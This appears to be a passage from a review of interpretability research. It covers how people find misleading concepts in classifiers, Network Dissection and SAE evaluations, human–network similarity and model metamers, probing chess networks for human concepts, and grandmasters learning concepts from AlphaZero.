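An interactive tool can help people notice concepts that cause a model to make mistakes. In *ESCAPE*, Ahn, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on a deliberately biased set of cat and dog photographs. For example, cages appeared more often with cats, so the classifier tended to mistake caged dogs for cats. Twenty-two people with experience in machine learning or statistics looked for such patterns. Half used ESCAPE, which groups similar images and helps users compare correct and incorrect predictions. The other half used a table of errors and a list of images with the classifier's label and confidence.

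| Misleading concept | Found with ESCAPE | Found with the simpler tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cage, suggesting a cat | 8 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Grass, suggesting a dog | 7 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Person, suggesting a dog | 6 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Red or pink object, suggesting a cat | 1 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Jeans or sky blue, suggesting a dog | 0 of 11 | 1 of 11 |

Ahn and colleagues report a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.39, so about three quarters of the concepts people proposed were real problems, but people found fewer than two in five of the real problems. The recall is close to the table's figure for ESCAPE, 22 of 55 possible discoveries. People mostly missed the weakest biases.

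The advantage for cages and grass is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not come from learned concepts. At this stage participants had no list of concepts and had to find patterns by looking at images. Grouping and comparing the images could have been enough to help them.

Finding a misleading concept also let the researchers improve the classifier. To address the association between grass and dogs, they removed the concept's direction from the representations of the 200 training images most strongly associated with it. Accuracy rose from 91.8 to 93.2 per cent, eliminating about one in six errors. Doing the same to 200 random images lowered accuracy slightly, to 91.5 per cent. In other tests the gains were smaller, between 0.4 and 0.7 percentage points.

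People sometimes find errors in the data instead of the model. In *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), ten people without expertise in deep learning explored the concepts of an ImageNet classifier. A couple of them noticed, without being asked to look, that photographs of tigers were labelled "tiger cat". Others got stuck on concepts with no clear theme. One participant understood a concept, the word "police" on a van, but couldn't see why it counted against the label "police van". The study had no comparison group, so people might have found the wrong labels just as easily by browsing the photographs.

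With a concept bottleneck model, a person can correct a single prediction without retraining anything. Suppose a model scores beer reviews by

$$s = -2 + 0.5\,c_{\text{appearance}} + c_{\text{aroma}} + c_{\text{palate}} + 2\,c_{\text{taste}},$$

and predicts a good rating when $s$ is above 0. (The weights are invented.) A reviewer praises the beer's appearance and aroma but complains that it feels watery and tastes of cardboard. If the model wrongly sets taste to 1, the score is 1.5 and the prediction is a good rating. A person who reads the review can change taste to 0, which lowers the score to −0.5 and reverses the prediction.

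Such corrections help only if people judge the concepts better than the model does. The crowdworkers in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues did a similar task, marking which concepts were in a photograph. Correct marks would always have produced the model's label, but theirs did so only about 64 per cent of the time. They had to fill in every value, whereas someone correcting a bottleneck model can change only those that look wrong. People correcting a model would still make some mistakes, and a mistaken change to a concept with a large weight can make a correct prediction wrong. An experiment that takes its corrections from the dataset's labels cannot measure how often this happens.

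## Do learned concepts match the categories people already use?

Many learned concepts overlap with human categories, but often loosely, and image networks ignore differences that matter a lot to people. Researchers have studied this by matching units or features to concepts that people have labelled in photographs, comparing which things people and networks treat as similar, and asking people to recognise synthetic inputs that produce the same representation in the network as a real one. These methods measure different things, so a network can do well on one and badly on another.

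### How closely a unit follows a label

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured how well a unit's activity outlines a labelled concept. They used photographs in which people had marked objects, parts, materials and other things, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, a program finds the regions where activation is in the top 0.5 per cent for the whole collection. It compares these with the regions labelled for each of 1,197 concepts. If $M$ is the set of highly active regions and $L$ the set of labelled ones, the unit's score for the concept is their intersection over union:

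$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}.$$

Suppose a small collection has 4,000 regions, and the wheel unit's top 0.5 per cent is 20 of them. People have labelled 60 regions "wheel", including 16 of the unit's 20. The union contains 20 + 60 − 16 = 64 regions, so the score for "wheel" is 16/64, or 0.25. The label "car" covers 300 regions, including 18 of the unit's 20, so its score is 18/302, or about 0.06. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if its score is above 0.04. Both labels pass, but they keep only the label with the highest score, so the unit would be a wheel detector.

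Freiesleben (*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, 2023) objects that the threshold is far too low. In the example, a unit could qualify as a wheel detector with only 4 of its 20 regions on wheels. He also notes that even the best units the researchers show score only about 0.3, which he takes to mean that the human and network regions match by only 30 per cent. This second criticism is less convincing, because the small number of regions that count as highly active limits a unit's score. If all 20 regions were inside cars, the unit would still score only 20/300, or 0.07, for "car". A low score can mean that the unit has little to do with the concept, or that it responds reliably to a small part of it.

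Bau and colleagues also asked people to check the labels. Raters saw 15 images, each highlighting the regions where a unit was most active, and said whether a phrase described most of the highlighted regions. The units came from AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained here to recognise places. The last two columns cover only units for which raters had already accepted a human-written label.

| Layer | Units with an accepted human-written label | A second group also accepted that label | Raters accepted the automatic label |
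|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels were worst in the first layer, where units respond to colours and textures that the label list had few words for. The program labelled one unit in the fourth layer "crosswalk", while a person had called it "horizontal lines". Someone who trusted the program's label might not expect the unit to respond to a window blind.

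The matches depend on how the network divides information among its units. The researchers rotated the representation in layer 5, replacing each unit with a random mixture of all 256. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, even though a network could compute the same outputs from the rotated representation. In BERT, by contrast, people found patterns in random directions as often as in neurons. The two studies used different tests as well as different networks, and a random direction is probably more likely to produce ten sentences with a common theme than to follow the outline of a labelled object.

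### Changing one attribute in a photograph

A feature can match a label because it detects something that usually accompanies the concept. For example, a feature for asphalt will be active in many photographs labelled "wheel". Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) developed a test for such cases in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* and applied it to SAEs trained on CLIP and DINOv2.

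The method first matches features to labels for whole photographs. Because a network can split one concept across several features (feature splitting), the method allows up to three features per label and counts the group as active if any of its features is. Suppose wheels appear in ten photographs, six of trucks and four of bicycles. A truck-wheel feature active in exactly those six has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6, which have a harmonic mean of 0.75. Adding a bicycle-wheel feature active in exactly the other four raises the harmonic mean to 1.

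They then use an image editor based on a generative model to change one attribute of a photograph, such as a bird's belly from solid to striped. If the features matched to "striped belly" really detect stripes on the belly, they should switch on in the edited copy, and the features for "solid belly" should switch off. The score is

$$S = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the share of pairs in which the features for the added attribute switch on, minus the share in which they switch off. $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same difference for the removed attribute. For example, if the "striped" features switch on in 40 per cent of pairs and off in 5 per cent, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.35. If the "solid" features switch on in 10 per cent and off in 30 per cent, $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.20, and the score is 0.55.

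The final collection had 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes in which the editor had removed an object. Untrained SAEs scored clearly lower than trained ones on both the matching score and the edit score, and their edit score was almost zero. Three measures used by other researchers failed this check on at least one of the two datasets, and one rated an untrained SAE above the trained ones.

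However, the two scores sometimes diverged for trained SAEs. In one common type of SAE, the match with the bird labels improved as the dictionary grew, up to 2,048 features, but the edit score peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. In everyday scenes, a better match didn't predict a better response to edits. Among thousands of features, a program can probably find some that fit the labels by coincidence or through a cue such as asphalt. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

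The edits were imperfect. The researchers rechecked a sample of bird pairs that had passed their automatic filter and rejected about one in ten. Such errors add noise to the scores but are unlikely to explain why the scores fell as the dictionaries grew.

### Why matching a label differs from being understandable

Klotz and colleagues use human-labelled concepts in place of human judgment, which makes it possible to score thousands of features without participants. But as they acknowledge, a feature can't match a concept that is missing from the labels. This method can therefore miss concepts that people understand easily, such as Laina and colleagues' cluster of babies.

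A match with a label doesn't guarantee that people understand a feature. Three features might together fit a label well, even if people can't see what the exemplars of one of them have in common. People might also know the label and still misjudge the feature in borderline cases. Matching is most useful when an auditor is looking for a particular concept, such as a person's gender. A low score on a general list of labels is poor evidence that a feature is incomprehensible.

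### Choosing the odd one out

Researchers can compare similarity judgments without a list of labels. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three images and picks the one least like the other two. THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of objects, comes with 4.7 million such judgments.

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) used a program to make the same kind of choice from the representations of the image classifier VGG16. For each pair among the three images, the program multiplies the two images' activations unit by unit and adds up the products. It treats the pair with the highest total as the most similar and picks the remaining image as the odd one out.

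Suppose one unit responds to round orange shapes and another to food. (The numbers are invented.)

| Image | Round and orange | Food |
|---|---|---|
| Orange | 3 | 2 |
| Basketball | 3 | 0 |
| Banana | 0 | 2 |

The total is 9 for the orange and the basketball, 4 for the orange and the banana, and 0 for the basketball and the banana. The program therefore picks the banana. A person who thinks about what the objects are would pick the basketball.

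Mahner and colleagues then computed a small number of dimensions that could predict the choices, 68 for people and 70 for VGG16. Each image has a non-negative value on every dimension, and most values are small or zero. Raters judged what each dimension was about without knowing whether it came from people or the network. The human dimensions were mostly about meaning, such as whether something is food. More of VGG16's dimensions were about appearance, such as whether something is round or green, or mixed appearance with meaning. Four other networks had a similar visual bias, though it was weaker in CLIP.

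Similarities between images based on the human dimensions had a correlation of 0.55 with those based on the network's dimensions. Some individual dimensions matched much better, with correlations of up to 0.80, but even closely matched ones could differ in meaning. For example, one human dimension and one network dimension both had their highest values for animals, but the network's dimension was very low for some animals and high for cages, mesh and natural objects.

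The researchers had already checked the network's dimensions by highlighting the image regions that mattered, generating synthetic images with high values and editing real photographs. All three checks seemed to support the names people had given the dimensions. The researchers found the mismatch only when they looked for images with a high value on one dimension and a low value on its counterpart. A person who saw only the top images would probably have named both dimensions "animals" and made wrong predictions about cages.

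Part of the difference may come from the task. People can use what they know about an object's purpose, which may not be visible in the photograph. Mahner and colleagues note that people might also rely mainly on appearance when they first recognise an object, even if they later judge similarity by meaning.

### Bringing the judgments closer

A network may have the information needed to agree with people but give it the wrong weight. In the example, doubling the food unit's activations gives the orange and the banana a total of 16, compared with 9 for the orange and the basketball. The basketball becomes the odd one out, as it was for the person.

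In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) showed that an adjustment of this general kind works in real networks. They fitted a linear transformation to human judgments from one dataset, and it substantially improved agreement with people on two others. Without such adjustments, a model's size and architecture had essentially no effect on agreement, while its training data and objective mattered much more. Networks represented food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects.

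Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tried to make image models agree better with human judgments on both coarse-grained and fine-grained distinctions. They trained one model to imitate human judgments and used it to adjust existing image models, which then agreed better with people. Colin and colleagues found that coarse-grained alignment goes with understanding, so it is plausible that people would also understand the adjusted models' features better, but confirming this would require testing how well people understand the features before and after the adjustment.

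There is a mathematical reason not to equate alignment with understandable units. Rotating a representation leaves the total for every pair of images unchanged:

$$(Qx) \cdot (Qy) = x \cdot y$$

for any rotation $Q$. The rotated layer of AlexNet would therefore lead to exactly the same odd-one-out choices as the original, although it had 80 per cent fewer concepts with a detector. A network could agree perfectly with people about similarity without having a single unit that they could understand.

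### Different images with the same representation

In research on colour vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same to a person. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to artificial networks. A model metamer is a synthetic image or sound that produces nearly the same representation as a natural one at some stage of a network.

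Take a stage that adds up two pixels and passes on only the sum. Pixels of 3 and 1 have the same representation as pixels of 1 and 3, because both sums are 4. No later stage can recover the difference. If $x_0$ is the natural input and $h$ the representation at the chosen stage, the researchers start from noise and change $x$ step by step to reduce

$$\frac{\lVert h(x) - h(x_0) \rVert}{\lVert h(x_0) \rVert}.$$

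If people ignore the same differences as the network, they should classify a metamer of a dog photograph as "dog". Feather and colleagues tested this with 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time. Twenty-two people classified metamers from five standard image classifiers, and 21 people classified metamers from five models trained on larger datasets.

Networks usually discard little information in their early stages, so metamers from these stages look much like the original photographs. People were less accurate with metamers from later stages, and close to the guessing rate with those from the last stages. Many of these late metamers look like noise, and people's wrong answers followed no reliable pattern. But the networks classified these metamers as they did the original photographs. Results were similar for two speech networks, where people had to identify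 a word from 793 possibilities.

Training with labels doesn't explain the problem, because people were also close to guessing on metamers from the final stages of networks trained without labels, although those from intermediate stages were sometimes easier to recognise. Training networks to rely less on texture didn't help either. Adversarial training, which exposes a network to tiny changes that would otherwise make it misclassify an image, made metamers easier to recognise in all five image models trained this way. Metamers from late stages were still harder to recognise than natural images, and people probably scored higher than they would have without fixed options, because they chose from only 16 categories.

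Other networks also tended to have trouble recognising the metamers that people couldn't recognise. This suggests that much of what a network ignores is peculiar to that network and unnecessary for the task. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) offers some support for this explanation. It reports that metamers generated from the late layers of a single network remained unrecognisable, while ensemble metamers, which match several networks at once, could look natural and recognisable.

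The result also depends on which of the many equivalent images a search finds. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search and found images much further from the original. For late layers of standard networks, these images were far easier to recognise than metamers, although other networks, not people, did the judging. A single representation can therefore correspond both to noise and to images with recognisable content.

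Metamers test everything a stage discards, so they can reveal mismatches that no list of labels would include. But they show little about how well people understand a single feature's response to ordinary photographs. The wheel unit might respond to every photographed wheel and also to noise that no camera would produce. People could then predict its activity well in everyday use and still be wrong about unusual or manipulated images.

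### Human concepts inside chess networks

Chess players have names for many strategic ideas, so researchers can test whether a strong chess network has learned them. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues trained probes to detect a broad range of human chess concepts in its network. They found evidence that it had acquired human chess knowledge, and showed where in the network and when during training various concepts appeared. *Do neural networks learn human concepts?*, a short AI Impacts overview that quotes this result, still calls the general question open.

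A 2025 study of a different network, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found that human concepts were easier to detect in early layers than in later ones. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues examined an 18-layer transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without searching through possible continuations. They trained probes to detect six concepts, including the knight outpost, a knight deep in the opponent's position protected by a pawn. In layers 2 to 5, the probes' accuracy reached about 85 per cent for some concepts. By layer 15 it was typically 50 to 65 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

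Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's later representations become "alien" as it optimises for strong play, but there are more ordinary explanations. An early layer is still close to the input, so a probe may be able to detect a concept from the positions of the pieces even if the network doesn't use it. Because the researchers recorded the representation for the network's chosen move, a probe for a kingside pawn advance might partly detect the move itself. Later layers may discard details of the position once they have affected the evaluation of the move, just as an image classifier discards pixel details. A probe's failure to read a human concept from a layer doesn't show that a non-human concept has replaced it.

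Researchers could help distinguish between these explanations by probing an untrained copy of the network, as in the earlier test of BERT, or by switching off a concept's direction to see whether the network chooses different moves.

The researchers also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that randomises the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, so memorised openings are useless. They collected 240 positions with expert labels. The table gives the percentage accuracy of probes trained on standard chess.

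| Concept | Sparse direction: standard | Sparse direction: Chess960 | Logistic regression: standard | Logistic regression: Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing queenside pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 72.5 |
| Advancing kingside pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 | 77.2 | 70.4 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2 | 72.9 | 70.6 | 69.2 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 79.6 | 67.9 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 72.9 | 63.3 |
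| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 | 81.8 | 72.6 |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop as 10 to 20 per cent and attribute it to memorised patterns. In the table, it ranges from about 1 to 12 percentage points. Every probe still scored well above 50 per cent, so part of what it had learned carried over to unfamiliar positions. The network also plays Chess960 much worse than standard chess, so its representation of the concepts is probably affected too.

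The studies of AlphaZero and the transformer are compatible. Both found human concepts, though the networks differed in design and training. Neither study tested whether people could understand what else the networks had learned. Schut and colleagues addressed that question more directly in their work with grandmasters.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

If networks and people tend to learn the same concepts, the structure of the world may be the reason. John Wentworth, an AI alignment theorist, proposed this as the natural abstraction hypothesis. A container of gas has an enormous number of molecules, but a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure, summarise almost everything about them that matters at a distance. Wentworth's hypothesis is that most of the world allows such summaries, that human concepts largely correspond to them, and that a wide range of learning systems will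 find them too. According to Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, researchers hope to use such a theory to translate between different systems' concepts and to find human values among an AI's concepts.

There is good evidence that different networks learn some of the same things. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions from networks with varied designs and tasks. Some appeared across networks, including ones that represented meaning as well as simple image statistics. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* compared 162 models and found that the dimensions they shared captured high-level properties of objects. Models with more of these dimensions better predicted activity in a part of the macaque brain that responds to objects (r = 0.74). The finding about ensemble metamers is consistent with this, since matching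 several networks at once should favour what they have in common.

But vision models also tend to learn from similar photographs, which people took and often labelled. The networks could learn similar concepts because the photographs already reflect human interests. A stronger test would compare networks trained on very different kinds of data about the same world.

The differences between networks and people are harder to interpret. VGG16's animal dimension included cages, which the hypothesis wouldn't predict for a good learner. Defenders of the hypothesis could reply that the network was too weak or its training too narrow to find the natural concept. That is possible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to falsify unless they specify in advance how capable a network must be. Model size also has little effect on agreement with human judgments, which counts against the simplest version of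 the hypothesis, in which larger models automatically acquire human categories.

### Does understandability fall and rise with capability?

Chris Olah, a co-author of *Zoom In*, conjectured that models become harder, then easier, then harder again to understand as they grow more capable. In this view, very simple models are easy to understand because they compute so little. Somewhat stronger ones are harder because their concepts are confused. As models approach human ability, they become easier to understand because their concepts become crisp and familiar. Models that surpass people are harder again because they develop concepts that people don't have.

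Image models provide only limited support for Olah's conjecture. Zimmermann and colleagues' automated interpretability scores rose early in ResNet-50's training and then declined, and more accurate models tended to have less understandable units. These declines could be the last part of Olah's curve, or the first decline, with the rise still to come. They could also occur because superposition makes units a poor choice for comparison. The conjecture doesn't include a measure of capability or locations for the turning points, so almost any trend would fit some part of it.

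The chess transformer doesn't test the conjecture either, because its later layers are stages of one computation, not more capable models. For a much better test, researchers could save copies of a chess network as it improves from beginner to superhuman strength, find features in each copy, and have a group of similarly skilled players interpret them. If the conjecture is right, the players' understanding should rise as the network approaches their level and fall after it surpasses them. Researchers would need more than probes, which test only for concepts people already have and would miss unfamiliar ones that players could learn.

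### Human concepts, but not in single units?

Freiesleben accepts that networks may learn human concepts but doubts that single units represent them. He sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or changing it must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. *Network Dissection* tests only the first condition. Klotz and colleagues test it more strictly by editing photographs, but they don't test the second because they leave the network unchanged.

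When researchers removed units in 2018, accuracy for the affected classes fell by about 8 per cent on average, though by 50 per cent in one extreme case. Up to 37 units in one network matched "airplane", and Freiesleben predicts, but has not shown, that removing all of them would still do little harm. If he is wrong, the concept may be spread redundantly over these units, so that no single unit is necessary but together they play the role he asks for. His argument is strong against calling any one of them "the airplane unit", but weaker against saying that the group represents aeroplanes.

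The rotation experiment also shows that units are not arbitrary, because random mixtures of them matched far fewer concepts. This is compatible with Colin and colleagues' finding that people understood features better than units. Features are carefully chosen combinations of units, so units can be better than most directions but worse than the best ones. Freiesleben mainly discusses units in supervised networks, but his two conditions would be just as useful for testing SAE features.

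Freiesleben also argues that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. As evidence of human concepts, he cites work in which changing a representation along a direction for the colour red affected how strongly an image classifier favoured "fire engine". For non-human concepts, he cites adversarial examples, such as a photograph of a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon after faint noise is added. Such noise may exploit patterns that are useful for classification. For example, a fine texture might be common in photographs of sweaters and help a network recognise them, even though people never use it. He suspects that there are more useful non-human concepts than human ones, and thinks it is an open question whether people could understand them.

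## Can people learn concepts that only the machine has?

Four of the world's best chess players chose AlphaZero's moves more often after they had studied examples of concepts from its network. The experiment was small and had no control group, so it is only weak evidence that the players learned those particular concepts.

The question goes back to a diagram that Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, published in 2022. In it, a circle H of the concepts that people have overlaps a circle M of the concepts that machines have. The overlap might include wheels, and the part of M outside it contains the concepts that only machines have. The usual example of a machine-only concept comes from the second game of a 2016 match in the board game Go, when the program AlphaGo surprised both the commentators and its opponent, the champion Lee Sedol, with its 37th move. Presumably the move was based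 on some general pattern, but nobody has put that pattern into words.

The boundaries are less sharp than the circles suggest. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect that even concepts in the overlap would differ between people and machines on closer inspection. VGG16's "animal" dimension, which included cages, is an example.

A machine can also outplay people without having any concepts they lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) name three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people don't have. They looked for the last two in AlphaZero, where *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already found many human concepts.

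### From a plan to a direction

AlphaZero uses a network to evaluate positions and suggest moves, and a search to explore possible continuations. Schut and colleagues took two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger would be expected to score about 61 per cent against the weaker. They kept positions from AlphaZero's games in which the two versions chose different moves. These disagreements probably come from something AlphaZero learned late in training.

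For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with a worse one that it had considered. Let $z_t^+$ be the network's representation after $t$ moves of the chosen continuation, and $z_t^-$ the representation after $t$ moves of the worse one. The concept is the direction $v$ that solves

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t.$$

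The condition means that the concept is at least as strong at each step of AlphaZero's plan as at the same step of the alternative. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Minimising the total size of the weights favours a direction that involves few units. This is a convex optimisation problem, which means that a program can't get stuck on a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood. (A list of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a usable version has to demand some positive difference.)

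Comparing the chosen plan with only one alternative usually leaves many possible directions. Suppose a layer has two units, with activations of 3 and 2 in the chosen plan and 2 and 1 in the worse one. Each unit is more active in the chosen plan by 1, so if the program requires a difference of at least 1, it could use the first unit, the second or a mixture of the two. Now add another rejected plan with activations of 2 and 3. Only the first unit is more active in the chosen plan than in both alternatives, so the best solution is a weight of 1 on that unit and 0 on the other. Schut and colleagues compared each plan with several alternatives that branched off at different moves to narrow the possible directions in this way. They hoped that this would also make polysemantic directions less likely.

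They searched two late layers. To choose them, they fed 17,184 positions through the network and counted the independent directions that the representations covered. In one layer, positions from AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and positions from grandmasters' games covered 7,857. In the other, the numbers were 6,771 and 6,544. These differences of 3 to 5 per cent suggest that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games don't. But a direction counts in full even if the representations barely vary along it, so the count can't show that the extra directions are useful concepts.

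### Keeping what another network can learn

Most of these directions were useless for teaching. Some applied to only one position, and others represented things that chess players already knew. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tried to teach each concept to a student network, a copy of AlphaZero saved earlier in training. They used the latest copy that agreed with the finished AlphaZero on the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's positions. This student could play chess but apparently didn't know the concept.

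The researchers taught each concept using prototypes, which are positions where the concept's direction separates AlphaZero's plan from a worse one. In one prototype, most players would capture on the kingside with a rook and continue the attack on Black's king. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and slowly regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. The researchers trained the student on some of a concept's prototypes until its move probabilities resembled the teacher's, then tested it on others. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

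The students trained on prototypes did much better than others trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student chose the right moves in new prototypes as often as a copy of AlphaZero trained by self-play for 10,000 to 250,000 iterations.

However, students trained on prototypes also did better than students trained on random positions when both were tested on random positions. The prototypes may have been good teaching material in general, so part of the improvement may have had little to do with any one concept. People who study the same kind of material could also improve for this reason.

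### Keeping what looks new

A teachable concept might still be one that people already use. Schut and colleagues therefore checked whether each direction fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. From each collection of games, they computed a set of basis directions and tried to rebuild $v$ from the first $k$ of them. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

$$\min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^{\text{human}} \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}} \Big\rVert^2 .$$

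For example, let $v$ have weights of 0.6 and 0.8 on two units. If the only human basis direction is the first unit, the error is 0.8², or 0.64. If the only AlphaZero direction is the second unit, the error is 0.6², or 0.36. The novelty score is the difference, 0.28. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. At these rates, about 24 of 1,000 candidates would pass the teaching test, and 17 or 18 would pass both.

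A positive score is limited evidence of novelty because it means only that AlphaZero's games describe the concept better than human games do. The concept may still appear in human games. Even if a plan never appears there, strong players may know it but think it too slow or too risky against a human opponent.

### Four grandmasters

The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Schut and colleagues based this choice on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best what is just beyond their present ability. A concept at the edge of chess knowledge would be too advanced for most players.

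Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round. They first chose a move in every puzzle without help, then saw the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

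The 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues gave the results as percentages. The third column of the table is a reconstruction that assumes each grandmaster had 12 or 16 puzzles per round. The last column has the counts from the 2025 version.

| Grandmaster | Correct before and after, 2023 | Reconstructed counts | Counts published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% → 42% | 0/12 → 5/12 | 0/12 → 5/12 |
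| 2 | 33% → 58% | 4/12 → 7/12 | 4/12 → 7/12 |
| 3 | 25% → 42% | 3/12 → 5/12 | 3/12 → 5/12 |
| 4 | 38% → 44% | 6/16 → 7/16 | 6/16 → 7/15 |
| All | – | 13/52 → 24/52 | 13/52 → 24/51 |

The reconstruction matches the published counts except for one puzzle in grandmaster 4's last round. The 2025 version still reports a gain of 6 percentage points for this player, which fits a score of 7 out of 16. A score of 7 out of 15 would be a gain of 9 points. With either total, the grandmasters' combined score rose from 25 per cent to 46 or 47 per cent.

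### How much of the gain was learning?

All four grandmasters improved, but Grandmaster 1 accounts for 5 of the 11 additional correct answers. The other three together went from 13 correct out of 40 to 19 out of 39, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error appears to be too small. Given eight rises, two falls and a net gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives at least 0.32. The 95 per cent confidence interval would then run from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles at its narrowest. This still excludes zero, but the calculation treats the concepts as independent even though each grandmaster contributed scores on several.

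Players attempted different puzzles before and after teaching. The researchers assigned the puzzles at random, so neither round should have been systematically easier, but with four puzzles per concept, chance has a large effect on the scores. A player who has a 35 per cent chance of solving any puzzle and learns nothing will get a different score on a second set of four about 70 per cent of the time. The result for a single concept is therefore weak evidence of whether the player learned it, both for the eight concepts with rising scores and for the two with falling scores.

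Practice may explain part of the improvement. By the last round, the grandmasters had seen many of AlphaZero's solutions and knew that the right move was often strange. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first two rounds could have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general, but argue that such experienced players routinely look for unobvious ideas anyway. That may limit the effect, but grandmaster 1, who found none of AlphaZero's moves at first, had plenty of room to improve by adjusting to the kind of answer required.

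Only AlphaZero's move counted as correct, even though another move may be nearly as good in a difficult position, so the scores also measure how well people predict AlphaZero. A player who chose another move may still have seen the idea. According to the preprint, grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one.

A control group could distinguish between these explanations. Its members would spend the same amount of time studying AlphaZero's solutions to random positions from its games, then take the same final test. The researchers made this comparison with student networks, but not with people. Few players are as strong as these four, so a larger experiment would probably need weaker players and simpler concepts. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions require a larger study.

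### What one of the concepts looks like

A grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for one concept before being taught it and two of the four afterwards. The researchers tentatively describe this concept as using short-term threats against the opponent's weaknesses to gain long-term advantages, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moves the bishop further forward, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance leaves Black's king more exposed, which justifies the apparent loss of time. White can later give up the queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth 6, and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

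In another puzzle, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn near its own king. The grandmaster missed this idea too, and after studying it called the queen move "useful" but the pawn advance "not natural".

Both plans break rules that players learn early, about protecting the king and not giving up valuable pieces for too little in return, but the researchers admit that it isn't obvious what else the plans have in common. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are familiar ideas. AlphaZero may be combining known concepts in positions where people wouldn't think of them, which fits the researchers' guess that people have stronger prior beliefs about which ideas suit which positions. Such combinations would be new knowledge but wouldn't require a new basic concept.

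The jump from 0 to 2 is also poor evidence that the grandmaster learned this concept. A player with a constant 35 per cent chance of solving each puzzle would go from 0 correct to 2 or more about 8 per cent of the time. Among 13 concepts, we would expect one such case even if nobody learned anything.

### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples alone. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that in general people will need new words for machine concepts, just as they coined "doomscrolling" when they needed a short name for a new habit. They give several reasons:

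- A useful word has the right level of detail. It applies to many cases but still says something specific, unlike a complete description of a network's calculations or a bare score for its performance.
- People can combine words. Someone who knows "house" can understand "houseboat", and someone who knows a word for a machine concept could ask for more of it, less of it, or some of it together with something else.
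- An unfamiliar word reminds people that they don't yet know what it means. If researchers had given the "sentiment neuron" a new name, readers would have been less likely to assume that it matched the human idea of sentiment.

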